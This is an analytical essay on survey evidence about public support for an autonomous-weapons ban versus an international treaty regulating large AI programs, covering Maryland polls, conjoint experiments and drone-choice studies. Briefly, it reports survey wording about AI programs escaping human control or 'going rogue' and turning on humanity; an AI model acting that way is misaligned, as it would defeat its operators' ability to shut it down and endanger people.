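In February 2024 the Program for Public Consultation, a research group at the University of Maryland, asked American voters about two treaties, one that would ban lethal autonomous weapons and one that would regulate large-scale AI programs. Both would give an international agency the power to inspect. Support was 81% for the weapons treaty and 77% for the AI treaty. These figures are far more comparable than those from any pair of separate polls, because they come from one survey in one week and the two treaties have nearly the same enforcement provisions. However, only a third of the respondents considered both treaties, so the two groups only partly overlap.

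### The two treaties

Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, report on a public consultation survey of 3,610 registered voters. After the briefings and arguments, respondents rated each proposal from 0 (not at all acceptable) to 10 (very acceptable), then said whether they favoured or opposed it. Experts on each side of the debate reviewed the text beforehand, and the researchers changed it in response.

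The Program for Public Consultation's *Survey on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains the full wording. Respondents first read a description of AI and its possible benefits, such as new drugs and several trillion dollars of economic growth. They then read about its dangers and considered proposals for American law: tests for AI that decides on loans or medical claims, limits on deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio and video), and a new federal agency. The treaties came last, after respondents had read a good deal about faulty and misused AI, including a fraud-detection program that wrongly accused thousands of people. Reading this material first may have raised support for both treaties.

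The weapons briefing said the military wants such weapons because an army can deploy thousands of them without a matching number of people to control them. It also raised the worry that they might fire on civilians. Under the proposed treaty, AI could still help a weapon find its target and aim, but a person would decide whether to fire. Member states would disclose how they use AI in weapons and admit inspectors from a UN agency. Countries that stayed out would come under pressure to adopt the ban.

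Respondents then considered four arguments. 89% found it convincing that weapons without human control are too risky, an argument illustrated with a swarm of drones firing on a major city. 54% found the counterargument convincing that AI weapons would be more accurate than people and keep soldiers safer, and that a treaty would give an advantage to countries that cheated or never signed. 60% found it convincing that the treaty is unnecessary because existing law already prohibits indiscriminate weapons. 77% found it convincing that nobody can know how the weapons will perform before they reach a battlefield, where they might malfunction or be hacked.

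None of these arguments makes the moral case that a machine should not decide to kill a person, however accurate it is. Two thirds of the opponents in the Ipsos surveys chose that objection. The Maryland figure therefore measures support for a ban after respondents had read safety arguments for it, not how they would have responded to a moral argument.

For the AI treaty, respondents read that some experts fear highly autonomous programs could escape human control and cause massive harm, while others consider this fear unrealistic and unsupported by evidence. They also read that more than half of the AI experts in one survey saw at least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes, possibly including human extinction. Treaty members would agree on rules to ensure that large AI programs can always be shut down by their operators, are secure against hacking and misuse, and have no major unintended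 consequences. An international agency would monitor and inspect. The Program for Public Consultation compared this agency to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the model that OpenAI's leaders had proposed the year before.

There was one argument on each side. The argument in favor was that AI problems cross borders, with examples ranging from hacked power grids to programs that "go rogue" and turn on humanity, and 85% found it convincing. The argument against was that a global agency with access to private businesses would violate national sovereignty and abuse its power, and 58% found it convincing. Since the two shares add up to 143%, at least 43% of respondents must have found both convincing. The minimum is also 43% for the first two arguments about weapons. Evidently many people found an argument against each treaty convincing but still supported the treaty.

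The table shows the final answers. Almost nobody declined to choose.

| Group | Favour the weapons treaty | Favour the AI treaty | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All voters | 80.9% | 76.6% | 4.3 |
| Republicans | 77.1% | 71.0% | 6.1 |
| Democrats | 85.4% | 83.6% | 1.8 |
| Independents | 77.7% | 71.0% | 6.7 |

Neither treaty was unusually popular or unpopular among the nine proposals. Support ranged from 72% (making companies disclose how they trained their AI) to 86% (outlawing the distribution of pornographic deepfakes without consent). The weapons treaty had as much support as mandatory tests for AI that makes important decisions (81%). The AI treaty had as much support as government audits (77%) and slightly more than the new federal agency (74%).

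### Whether four points is more than chance

According to the questionnaire, Kull and colleagues divided the sample at random into thirds, A, B and C. Groups A and B considered the weapons treaty, and groups B and C the AI treaty, so about 2,400 people answered each question and about 1,200 answered both. The stated margin of error is 1.3 to 1.8 points. The textbook formula gives the lower figure for the proposal on mandatory tests, which went to the full sample and won 81% support, and the higher figure for the proposal on training data, which went to two thirds of the sample and won 72%.

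The margin on a gap is wider than the margin on a single percentage. For two separate groups of *n* people, in which shares *p* and *q* are in favour, it is

1.96 × √[(*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)) / *n*].

With *p* at 0.809 and *q* at 0.766, the margin of error for the difference is 1.9 points if *n* is the full 3,610, 2.3 points for the two thirds who answered each question, and 2.7 points for half the sample. The gap of 4.3 points exceeds all three. The true margin is made a little smaller by the tendency of people who answered both questions to give similar answers, and a little larger by the weighting of the sample, which the stated margins evidently ignore. Even if weighting doubled the variance, the margin for two thirds of the sample would be 3.3 points. Sampling error is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap.

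However, the formula assumes a random sample, and these respondents came from opt-in panels, so the 81% and 77% figures are less certain than it implies. The gap between them is more reliable, unless the use of panels biased answers on one subject more than on the other. For example, if panel members are more comfortable with software than the average voter but no more comfortable with weapons, the survey understates support for the AI treaty and overstates the gap.

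The random division into thirds allows a better test than the published one. Comparing group A, which saw only the weapons treaty, with group C, which saw only the AI treaty, would come close to a proper experiment. Comparing B with C on the AI treaty would show whether people answer differently when they have just considered weapons. The published results pool the groups, so neither comparison can be made from them.

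The party figures are less precise than the national ones. The questionnaire doesn't give the number of respondents in each party, but the national and party percentages are consistent only if roughly two fifths were Republicans, slightly more were Democrats and about one in seven were independents. With those shares, the margin of error on the gap in support between the two treaties is about 4 points for Republicans, 3 for Democrats and 6 or 7 for independents. Republicans therefore did favour the weapons treaty more than the AI treaty, but the Democratic gap of 1.8 points could easily be chance, and the gap among independents is borderline.

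The survey can't establish whether the subject matters more to Republicans than to Democrats, because the two gaps differ by 4.3 points and the margin on that difference is between 4 and 5. Comparing congressional districts doesn't help much either. Support for the weapons treaty was 8 points higher than support for the AI treaty in the most Republican districts and 4 points higher in the most Democratic ones, but it was 9 points higher in districts that lean Democratic and 2 points lower in those that lean Republican. Those groups are small, and the pattern looks like noise. The argument about sovereignty and private business convinced 62% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats. That division is wider than either argument against the weapons treaty produced, and it is one sign that the parties did see the AI treaty differently.

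The gap looks smaller still in the ratings from 0 to 10, where 68% of respondents rated the weapons treaty above 5 (labelled "just tolerable") and 67% rated the AI treaty above 5. Including those who chose 5, the shares are 83.8% and 84.1%. Independents, who favoured the weapons treaty by almost 7 points in the final question, rated the AI treaty above 5 slightly more often (58% against 56%). Respondents therefore found the two treaties about equally tolerable, and a difference appeared only when they had to say yes or no. At least 7.5% rated the AI treaty 5 or higher but then did not favour it, compared with at least 2.9% for the weapons treaty. The gap seems to come from people with lukewarm views, whose answers are the most likely to depend on how the researchers presented each treaty.

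### Other differences between the two questions

The two presentations differed in several ways besides the subject.

| Feature | Weapons treaty | AI treaty |
|---|---|---|
| What it would do | Ban | Regulate |
| Main target of inspections | Armed forces | Largely private companies |
| Order | First | Second, for those who saw both |
| Arguments | Two for, two against | One for, one against |
| Last argument before the answer | For | Against |
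| Experts who doubt the danger | Not mentioned | Mentioned |
| Reminder before the answer | Full terms, including inspections | One sentence, without inspections |

Some of these differences probably favored the weapons treaty. Its briefing ended with supporters' arguments, whereas the AI briefing ended with the warning about a global agency. The AI briefing also cited experts who see no evidence for the danger, which gave doubters a respectable reason to oppose the treaty, and the weapons briefing had no equivalent. Citing those experts seems fair, since AI experts do disagree about loss of control and the briefing immediately followed with a survey of experts that supported the concern.

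Other features of the survey should have lowered support for the weapons treaty relative to the AI treaty. The weapons treaty was a ban, which is a stronger measure than regulation, although it would still have let armies use AI for everything up to the decision to fire. Respondents also read that rivals could gain by cheating on the weapons treaty. They did not read the equivalent and perhaps more effective argument against the AI treaty, that rivals might gain by building powerful AI while the United States held back. The short reminder respondents saw when they made their choice also made the AI treaty sound milder than it was.

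The fixed question order could have raised or lowered support for AI inspections. Someone who has just endorsed UN inspections of weapons may endorse inspections of AI to be consistent, or may feel that one new agency is enough.

These influences don't obviously cancel out, and their combined effect can't be estimated from the published figures. They could easily produce a four-point gap, since the AI Policy Institute moved support for a ban on data centres by 19 points just by changing the alternative. The survey is much better evidence that the two levels of support are close than that they differ. After reading the case for and against two similarly intrusive treaties, about four fifths of voters favoured each. Among Republicans, the more sceptical party, 71% favoured international inspections of large AI programs, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the public wants autonomous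 weapons regulated but regards general AI risk as science fiction.

### The weapons treaty again in 2025

The researchers repeated much of the survey with 1,202 adults between 30 July and 7 August 2025, but left out the treaty on large-scale AI, so they did not measure the gap between the two subjects again. Respondents received the same briefing and arguments on the weapons treaty as in 2024. Support for it fell from 81% to 74%, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The shares who found the two supporting arguments convincing fell from 89% to 81% and from 77% to 74%, while the shares convinced by the two counterarguments rose from 54% to 60% and from 60% to 64%.

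The margin of error on the change is about 3 points, so the 7-point fall is probably more than chance. But the researchers also switched from surveying registered voters to surveying all adults, and from one sample supplier to several others. The next table compares support in 2024 and 2025 for each proposal that appeared in both years.

| Proposal | All | Republicans | Democrats | Independents |
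|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty banning autonomous weapons | 81% → 74% | 77% → 75% | 85% → 77% | 78% → 63% |
| Tests for AI that makes important decisions | 81% → 79% | 76% → 84% | 88% → 81% | 71% → 63% |
| Audits of such AI already in use | 77% → 78% | 74% → 82% | 82% → 78% | 73% → 65% |
| Disclosure of training data | 72% → 74% | 67% → 77% | 81% → 76% | 64% → 61% |
| Labels on deepfakes | 83% → 80% | 83% → 83% | 85% → 81% | 76% → 65% |
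| No deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 84% → 80% | 83% → 83% | 86% → 78% | 80% → 75% |

Support for the weapons treaty barely changed among Republicans but fell by 8 points among Democrats and 15 among independents. That removed most of the difference between the parties, and the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds no significant difference between them.

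Most of the Democratic decline was not specific to weapons. Democratic support fell on all six proposals, by an average of 5 or 6 points on the five that don't concern weapons. Support among independents also fell on all six. Republican support for the tests, audits and disclosure rules rose by 8 to 10 points, which offset the losses among Democrats and independents, but the weapons treaty had no such offset. A Republican administration had taken office in the meantime, which may have made Republicans more comfortable with giving powers to the federal government. That would not have raised their support for a UN agency.

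The change from voters to adults is a likely reason for the fall among independents. In 2024, 74% of independents had read or heard a lot or some about recent developments in AI, and 8% had heard nothing at all. A year and a half later, the figures were 53% and 21%. Awareness would not have fallen during a period of enormous publicity for AI, so the second sample must have contained a different kind of independent, presumably including many who don't vote. Among Republicans, familiarity with AI and support for the treaty both hardly changed.

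Still, the new population can't easily account for the whole fall. If three in ten adults are not registered to vote, and support among registered voters had stayed at 81%, support among the others would have to be about 58% to bring the total down to 74%. The lowest figure for any group in the 2025 results was 62%, among people aged 55 to 64, and even people with incomes under $30,000 were at 66%. Unregistered adults could be less favourable than all of these groups, but it seems more likely that a change of panels, a real loss of support or both also contributed.

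The other answers show signs of a change of panels. Counterarguments became more convincing on domestic matters too. The warning that caution about AI will hurt innovation convinced 51% of respondents in 2024 and 60% in 2025, although support for the tests it was aimed at fell by only 2 points. The 2025 respondents seem to have been readier to find any objection convincing. Ratings of the weapons treaty barely changed, with 84% giving it a 5 or more in both years. As with the gap between the two treaties in 2024, the difference between the years appears in the final yes-or-no answers but almost disappears on the rating scale.

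The second sample was not asked about the AI treaty, so the difference between the treaty's 77% and the 2025 figure does not show that support for regulating AI has overtaken support for regulating weapons. If support for the treaty had changed by the average for the other proposals, it would have fallen by a point or two.

### Ratings of AI problems in 2018

An older survey asked Americans about both subjects as problems to manage, without proposing a rule for either. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, report the results from 2,000 adults YouGov surveyed in June 2018, more than four years before the release of ChatGPT. Each respondent considered five problems, drawn at random from a list of 13 and shown in random order. For each problem, respondents estimated how likely it was to affect large numbers of people within ten years, in the United States and around the world.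 They also rated how important it was for technology companies and governments to manage it carefully, from 0 (not at all important) to 3 (very important).

Three of the 13 problems are relevant here: autonomous weapons, "value alignment" (making AI systems act in line with human values), and the failure of a critical AI system. The last came closest to existential risk, since it described accidents with military or infrastructure systems that could kill at least a tenth of humanity. The averages are in the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C*.

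| Problem | Likelihood in the US | Likelihood worldwide | Importance (0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 55% | 62% | 2.58 |
| Value alignment | 60% | 64% | 2.55 |
| Critical AI system failure | 55% | 58% | 2.47 |

Autonomous weapons ranked third in importance among the 13 problems, behind data privacy and cyber attacks, and critical system failure ranked last, but the differences were tiny. About 770 people rated each problem, so the 0.03-point gap between weapons and value alignment is too small to show that people cared more about weapons. The 0.11-point gap between weapons and system failure may well be real, yet both averages lie about midway between "somewhat important" and "very important". Respondents' age made far more difference than the problem they rated. Of those over 73, 85% considered the problems very important, compared with 40% of those under 38.

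Zhang and Dafoe were puzzled that respondents rated system failure, an accident killing a tenth of humanity, as less important than value alignment, which the questionnaire had illustrated with AI systems that physically harm people while doing their jobs. They concluded that people gave lower ratings to dangers they considered unlikely. If so, the low score for system failure reflects doubt that it would happen soon, and respondents might still have regarded it as the worst of the 13 if they had expected it. Its description also included military systems, so it does not contrast clearly with autonomous weapons.

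Respondents rated autonomous weapons 7.6 points more likely to affect people around the world than people in the United States, by far the largest such gap on the list. The gap was 3.6 points for value alignment and 3.1 for critical system failure. Americans in 2018 apparently saw autonomous weapons as a danger mainly to people in other countries, but still considered them important to manage.

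## Experiments that vary the subject of an international agreement

The two treaties in the Maryland survey differed in much more than their subject, including the order of the questions and the last argument respondents read before answering. In a conjoint experiment, respondents choose between proposals whose features a computer has drawn at random, so proposals about weapons and proposals about other subjects have, on average, the same authors, enforcement and position on the screen. Two conjoint experiments, with more than 59,000 respondents in total, bear on whether people would rather have international rules for autonomous weapons or for AI in general. Neither was designed to compare those two subjects, and each lacks part of the comparison.

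### How a conjoint experiment works

Researchers list a few features of a proposal, such as its subject and means of enforcement, and a few possible values for each. A computer randomly picks one value per feature to create each of two proposals, then shows them side by side. The respondent chooses one and usually rates both, then repeats the task several times with new proposals.

Drawing features at random makes it possible to separate the effects of features that often occur together. An algorithm that puts people out of work may also discriminate against them, and someone who wants it prohibited could have either reason. To separate such reasons, *Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology* (Ehret 2022) drew the risk of unemployment, the degree of discrimination and five other features separately, and asked 932 people in five countries which of two algorithms they would prohibit.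 Economic and ethical features both had strong effects. Ehret's respondents judged algorithms, whereas respondents in the two larger experiments judged rules.

The next table shows six invented choices between treaties with two features, their subject and whether inspectors check compliance.

| Pair | Proposal A | Proposal B | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weapons, inspections | Powerful AI, no inspections | A |
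| 2 | Powerful AI, inspections | Weapons, no inspections | A |
| 3 | Weapons, no inspections | Powerful AI, no inspections | A |
| 4 | Powerful AI, inspections | Weapons, inspections | B |
| 5 | Weapons, inspections | Weapons, no inspections | A |
| 6 | Powerful AI, no inspections | Powerful AI, inspections | B |

The marginal mean of a value is the share chosen among all the proposals that contain it. Six of the twelve proposals concern weapons (one in each of the first four pairs and both in pair 5), and respondents chose four of them, so the marginal mean for weapons is 4/6, or 0.67. For powerful AI it is 2/6, or 0.33. The same calculation gives 0.83 for inspections and 0.17 for no inspections. Marginal means differ by 33 percentage points between the two subjects and by 67 between inspections and no inspections, so these imaginary respondents cared more about inspections than about whether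 the agreement covered weapons or powerful AI.

Pairs 5 and 6 pull the marginal means for the subject towards one half. When both proposals have the same subject, the respondent has to choose one and reject the other, whatever he or she thinks of that subject. In the four pairs with different subjects, the weapons treaty won three times, or 75%. In general, if a share *m* of the pairs have the same value of a feature, and one value wins a share *w* of the remaining pairs, the gap between the marginal means is

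(1 − *m*) × (2*w* − 1).

Here that is (1 − 1/3) × (2 × 0.75 − 1), or 0.33. Small gaps in published results therefore correspond to somewhat clearer preferences when respondents choose directly between the two values.

Marginal means based on choices don't measure how many people support a treaty. Respondents have to choose one of two proposals even if they like or dislike both, so the average over all proposals is always 0.5. The Maryland figures of 81% and 77% were shares of people in favour. Ratings come closer to measuring this share, so researchers usually collect them as well.

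A marginal mean above 0.5 doesn't prove that most people prefer that value either, because a minority with a strong preference can outweigh a majority with a weak one. Suppose 40% of respondents look only at the subject and always choose the weapons treaty. The other 60% choose by inspections, and if the two proposals have the same inspections, they choose the AI treaty. If the inspections match half the time, this second group chooses the weapons treaty in a quarter of the pairs that differ in subject. Respondents then choose the weapons treaty in 55% of those pairs (40% plus 15%), although 60% of them would prefer the AI treaty if nothing else differed.

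### Six subjects for a global agreement

*Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, a set of preliminary slides by Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, describes the experiment that comes closest to varying the subject of an international agreement. Searches found no published version. The experiment surveyed 45,135 adults in China, Germany, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States between June and August 2024. The polling firm Respondi matched the samples to each population's social and regional make-up. Respondents compared pairs of proposals for international AI governance, each with four features.

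| Feature | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Participating countries | 40, 80, 120 or 160 of 195 |
| Authors of the proposal | UN, EU, United States, China, or India and Brazil |
| Enforcement | None, domestic, multilateral or global |
| Focus | User data, job displacement, discrimination, misinformation, autonomous weapons or general risk |

Broad participation appealed to respondents most. Respondents in all six countries also preferred agreements written by the UN and favoured some form of enforcement. The weapons talks in Geneva have broad participation and take place under the UN, but they have not yet produced binding, enforceable rules.

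Proposals for an agreement focused on protecting user data did best. This is surprising because Gallego and colleagues asked the same people to rate their concern about seven risks and rank their top three, and autonomous weapons and job displacement came up most. The researchers wrote that they did not yet know why people's concerns and choices diverged.

Concern about weapons was widespread but not dominant. An even split of first choices among the seven risks would have given each 14%, and the scale on the chart of first choices ends at about 20%. Existential risk, which the chart describes as "catastrophic outcomes", appears to have come in the middle, behind weapons, jobs and misinformation. The description for autonomous weapons was "civilian casualties", which people can picture from any war in the news, so the two items differed in vividness as well as in subject.

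In the survey by Gallego and colleagues, respondents' choices between agreements did not match their concerns, which alone would have suggested that they most wanted an agreement on autonomous weapons. Zhang and Dafoe's importance ratings from 2018 should be read with similar caution, because the agreement people would choose can't be inferred from how important they consider a problem or how much they fear it.

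The slides plot the marginal means for each country without printing the values, so the exact effect of each focus in each country will not be known until a full paper reports it. The chart's scales, which cover all four features, start between 0.40 and 0.46 and end at about 0.55. The focus therefore cannot have moved the share chosen by much more than 10 percentage points from one half in any country, and it probably moved it less, since the number of participating countries mattered most.

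The sample is large enough to detect much smaller effects, so if the final paper shows no difference between weapons and general risk, the reason will not be too few respondents. Each respondent apparently judged three pairs of proposals, since one chart shows how many people supported at least four "out of 6 proposals". If the computer drew every focus equally often and the countries had samples of similar size, each focus appeared in about 7,500 proposals per country. The margin of error on the gap between two focuses would then be roughly 1.6 points in a single country and 0.7 points across all six countries.

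It is harder to establish what respondents understood by "general risk". The slide describing the design uses that label, but the results chart uses "All aspects" instead. Elsewhere, Gallego and colleagues write that people may find general coverage more effective or may want a focus on particular high-risk issues. This suggests that the option meant an agreement on AI as a whole, as opposed to one on a single problem. Such an agreement would presumably cover weapons, so someone who cares mainly about autonomous weapons could choose it for that reason. Someone else could reject it because an agreement on everything sounds unlikely to achieve much. Neither person would be expressing a view about powerful AI escaping human control.

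The list of concerns had a separate item for existential risk, but the list of agreements did not. The experiment can therefore show whether people prefer a weapons agreement to a broad one, but not whether they prefer either to an agreement aimed at preventing extinction or loss of control. Adding such an agreement to the list would have allowed that comparison.

The four features of the proposals also included no drawback such as slower innovation, higher taxes or a military disadvantage, although some respondents may have counted strong enforcement as a loss of sovereignty. *Preferences over AI Regulation*, by Gallego and Kuo, is part of the same research programme and suggests that this omission matters. Between April and August 2024, they tested three kinds of argument in the same six countries: arguments about the risks of AI, about the costs of regulation, and about ways to control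 AI without the government. All three could change support for regulation, and in most policy areas, which included privacy, jobs and security, mentioning the costs reduced support the most. Gallego and Kuo had expected the arguments to have similar effects across policy areas. If people imagine different drawbacks for a weapons agreement and a general one, part of any preference between the two comes from those drawbacks.

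### Workplace, policing and warfare

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, give full figures, including separate ones for military AI. In December 2025, they surveyed 14,239 adults from online panels in seven countries. Each respondent compared three pairs of proposals on AI in each of three fields, the workplace, policing and warfare, which appeared in random order. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI", was written by either government authorities or technology firms, and applied at either the national or the international level.

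Before each set of pairs, respondents read a short introduction. The one on warfare described AI that identifies and attacks targets, such as attack drones, automated defences and missile systems "that can operate with limited or no human oversight". Respondents also read that some people see a way to gain advantages on the battlefield, while others worry about human responsibility, arms races and compliance with the laws of war. The introduction comes close to describing autonomous weapons, but in many systems with limited oversight a person still approves each attack.

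The table shows how many points higher the marginal mean was for the first value than for the second. The margin of error is about 1.4 points for a single field and 0.9 for all three together.

| Field | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace | 12.1 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| Policing | 11.8 | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| Warfare | 13.7 | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| All three | 12.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

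People had somewhat firmer views about how to regulate military AI than AI in policing or the workplace. The preference for safety hardly depended on the field. It was 1.5 points stronger for warfare than for the workplace, which is within the margin of error of about 2 points. The preference for international rules was at least twice as strong for warfare as for either of the other fields, and these differences of about 3 points exceed the margin. The most popular combination of features (safety, government, international) led the least popular one by 22 points in warfare, 18 in policing and 15 in the workplace.

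All these gaps include pairs in which both proposals had the same value of the feature. The survey software never showed two identical proposals, so such pairs made up about 43% of the total for any given feature. With the formula above, the proposal aimed at safety won about 61% of the pairs in which the purposes differed. In warfare, the international proposal beat the national one in about 54% of the pairs in which the levels differed. That preference is real but too slight to be a mandate for a weapons treaty.

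The preference for international rules on warfare was slight, less than half as large as the effect of the order in which the proposals appeared. Respondents chose the first of the two proposals 55.8% of the time and the second 44.2%, a gap of almost 12 points. This order effect does not bias the results, because every value appeared equally often in both positions. Some 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check, but the results among those who passed were much the same, with slightly stronger preferences.

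Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that international rules were more popular for warfare because military AI has the most obvious effects on other countries. If so, the same reasoning should apply to a powerful AI system that escapes its operators, since it could spread across borders as easily as any file. None of the three fields covers that case. The workplace is a poor substitute because its introduction described call centres, warehouses and lost jobs, problems that national labour law already deals with.

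The introductions are a second possible explanation. The text on warfare mentioned arms races and the "international laws of war", whereas the other two texts contained nothing about foreign countries. Respondents who had just read the word "international" may have found an international proposal more fitting. The preference for international rules in a field was also 2.8 points stronger when that field came last than when it came first, about as large a difference as the one between warfare and the workplace. Randomizing the order keeps this effect from distorting the comparison between fields, but the shift suggests that the preference is not deeply held.

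Differences between countries were larger. The next table covers all three fields together, and its last column gives the margin of error for the preference between international and national rules.

| Country | Safety over innovation | International over national | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 9.3 | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| China | 1.3 | −4.0 | 1.3 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| India | 3.0 | 5.4 | 2.8 |
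| South Africa | 14.2 | 7.0 | 3.1 |
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| United States | 16.8 | 0.4 | 1.3 |

Respondents in five countries preferred international rules. Chinese respondents preferred national ones, and strongly so when the subject was warfare. Americans showed no clear preference, in warfare or overall, and the American estimate is precise enough to rule out a preference for international rules of more than about 2 points. China and the United States, which have the most advanced AI industries, were therefore the two countries where respondents were least inclined to prefer international rules.

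The American figure is consistent with the near tie in Fox News's poll. It is also consistent with the large majorities for both treaties in the Maryland survey, because respondents there did not have to choose between a treaty and national laws. Many Americans seem to like international rules without preferring them to national ones.

Americans prioritised safety much more clearly than level, with a gap of nearly 17 points. In China and India, the gap was small enough that it could have been due to chance. The wording may have inflated the preference for safety elsewhere, since "people's safety against AI harms" mentions a danger but "technological innovation" doesn't mention a particular benefit. Lundgren and Tallberg tried to offset this by mentioning both benefits and risks in each introduction. "Innovation" is also ambiguous in warfare, and some respondents may have thought of better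 defences for their own country while others thought of deadlier weapons for every country.

People who regarded AI as a risk to society preferred safety over innovation much more strongly than those who saw it as an opportunity. The two groups differed less on who should write the rules and at what level. The preference for international rules was sizeable among people who thought their country should cooperate on global problems even if that meant giving up some sovereignty, and practically absent among those who disagreed. These attitudes were not randomly assigned, so they may not have caused the differences in preference. Still, the pattern gives little reason to expect that greater alarm about AI would by itself create much demand for a treaty.

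The choices cannot show whether people want military AI regulated more than AI at work. Respondents had to choose one of two proposals to regulate, so the share chosen averages one half in each field. The ratings, from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support), also compare sets of rules only with each other, not with having no rules. Across all fields, the fitted average rating was about 4.5 for the least popular combination, national rules by technology firms to promote innovation, and about 4.8 for the most popular. The difference is small, and both averages are above the neutral point of 4.

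Before the experiment, respondents answered a separate question about whether AI requires regulation. The average answer was 5.3 on the same kind of scale, ranging from 4.8 in India to 5.6 in China. This question was about AI as a whole, and respondents did not answer a matching one about AI in warfare.

### A randomized choice between the two treaties

None of the studies found on either subject randomly assigns people to be asked about either a weapons treaty or a general AI safety treaty. The closest substitute may be in Gallego and colleagues' existing data, if their general option means what its first label suggests. The other candidate is the unpublished comparison between Maryland respondents who saw only one treaty and those who saw only the other.

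Such an experiment would need about 1,600 people for each treaty, fewer in total than the Maryland survey had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like the one between Maryland's 81% and 77%. Testing whether the reason given for a treaty changes that difference would take a larger sample: about 13,000 people, close to the size of Lundgren and Tallberg's, to detect a change of 4 points with two treaties and two reasons, as in the table of invented questions at the start.

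Writing two treaties that differ only in subject would be harder. Researchers can remove most of the other differences between the Maryland presentations, but inspectors would still have to visit armies under a weapons treaty and companies under an AI treaty. Respondents will also assume details that the text leaves out, such as Russian cheating on a weapons treaty or Chinese competition under an AI treaty. Researchers can measure how much these assumptions matter by stating the details and varying them one at a time, as experiments on autonomous weapons have done with military advantage and accuracy.

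## Experiments on support for autonomous weapons

Approving the use of autonomous weapons in a scenario, approving their development and supporting a treaty against them are separate attitudes, and an experiment that measures one is weak evidence about the others. For example, someone may want a commander to use an autonomous drone in one mission because it would endanger fewer civilians, but oppose building thousands of them and support a treaty that bans them for every army. Most experiments on autonomous weapons have measured attitudes toward use or development. They are most useful for showing what people assume about the weapons when a pollster gives no details, and how much their opposition depends on those assumptions.

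### Military advantage and the dispute about fair conditions

In Carpenter's 2013 survey, 55% of Americans opposed autonomous weapons without hearing any reason to have them. In *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), Horowitz tested how hearing such reasons affects people's views. He asked some respondents a question much like Carpenter's, with no context, and gave others scenarios that raised issues such as military effectiveness and protecting American troops. Some read that autonomous weapons were more effective than other weapons, and others that they were not.

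Given no context, 48% of respondents opposed autonomous weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure. In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, a reply to criticism from Carpenter, Horowitz explained that support rose when the weapons appeared more necessary. He had concluded that it was too early to claim that public opposition meant autonomous weapons violated the Martens clause.

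Carpenter objected that Horowitz had tested only circumstances that favour the weapons. Nobody in his experiment read about weapons that malfunctioned, killed civilians or made wars more likely, although people in her own survey had raised such fears when asked to explain their answers. She argued that Horowitz would have been the first to complain if she had described robots turning on their masters. She compared his scenarios to asking whether people would allow torture that was certain to stop a ticking bomb. More people say yes to that, but only because they are told to assume that torture will work, which opponents dispute.

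She also denied that the results had any bearing on the law. She argued that conscience concerns what people think is right, while Horowitz had asked about military necessity. In a comment under the published version of Horowitz's reply, she described this as "asking people to turn their consciences off long enough to answer your survey questions".

Horowitz replied that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience, only to show that opposition depends on context. He had left out a condition in which autonomous weapons were worse than other weapons, because Carpenter had already found that most people opposed them and he expected such a condition to increase opposition further. He considered favourable conditions a harder test of that opposition, since it would have been remarkable if people had still opposed the weapons under them. He added that questions without context are also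 biased, because pacifists will oppose autonomous weapons for being weapons, and people who have never thought about the subject may make up an opinion on the spot.

Because participants were randomly assigned, the experiment shows that favourable information raised support, even though it left out unfavourable information. But it is weak evidence of how people would respond in a real debate, where they hear both sides. The Maryland survey comes closer because it presented both. In that survey, 54% found the military case for the weapons convincing, yet 81% favoured the ban. The comparison is loose, since the Maryland question was about a treaty rather than use of the weapons, but it suggests that the case for military advantage is less persuasive when opponents can answer it.

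Carpenter also pointed out that half of Horowitz's respondents remained opposed even after favourable descriptions, slightly more than the 48% who were opposed without any context. The two figures presumably come from different questions or different ways of counting unsure respondents, since otherwise they would mean that the favourable descriptions had increased opposition.

A scenario may also measure support for the mission instead of the weapon. In *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Millar and Moon (2015) give the example of asking whether a government should use "phased cyclotrons" to guard against terrorism. People can answer without knowing what a phased cyclotron is, because they know what they think about terrorism. Scenarios about protecting soldiers have the same problem, since many kinds of weapon do that. Millar and Moon also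 warn that mentioning terrorists or dying soldiers can make people angry, and that anger makes moral judgments more punitive. But when a question gives no context, respondents fall back on the killer robots they remember from films, which Millar and Moon call "Terminator Bias."

### Civilian casualties and the choice between two drones

Experiments can avoid these problems by describing a single mission and letting people choose between an autonomous weapon and a similar one under human control. Neither pacifism nor the mission itself then favours one weapon over the other. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka did this in *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2023) with 999 American adults from the online panel Prolific. Respondents read that their country had joined a UN-mandated force fighting the Boko Haram insurgency in Nigeria. Intelligence pointed to a training camp in a village, and the commander was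 deciding which of two drones should strike it. A human pilot would choose the target of the remote-controlled drone, and a computer program would choose the target of the autonomous one. Either drone would keep UN troops out of danger but might mistake civilians for insurgents.

The researchers randomly gave each respondent one of five versions. One contained no further information. The other four included data from previous operations on how often each drone misidentified civilians, and one of these added that military officers would be held accountable if the strike unlawfully killed civilians. Respondents then said which drone they preferred.

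| Information about the risk to civilians | Respondents | Chose the autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 216 | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | 202 | 14% |
| Equal, and officers are accountable | 189 | 16% |
| Somewhat higher for the remote-controlled drone | 188 | 62% |
| Much higher for the remote-controlled drone | 204 | 67% |

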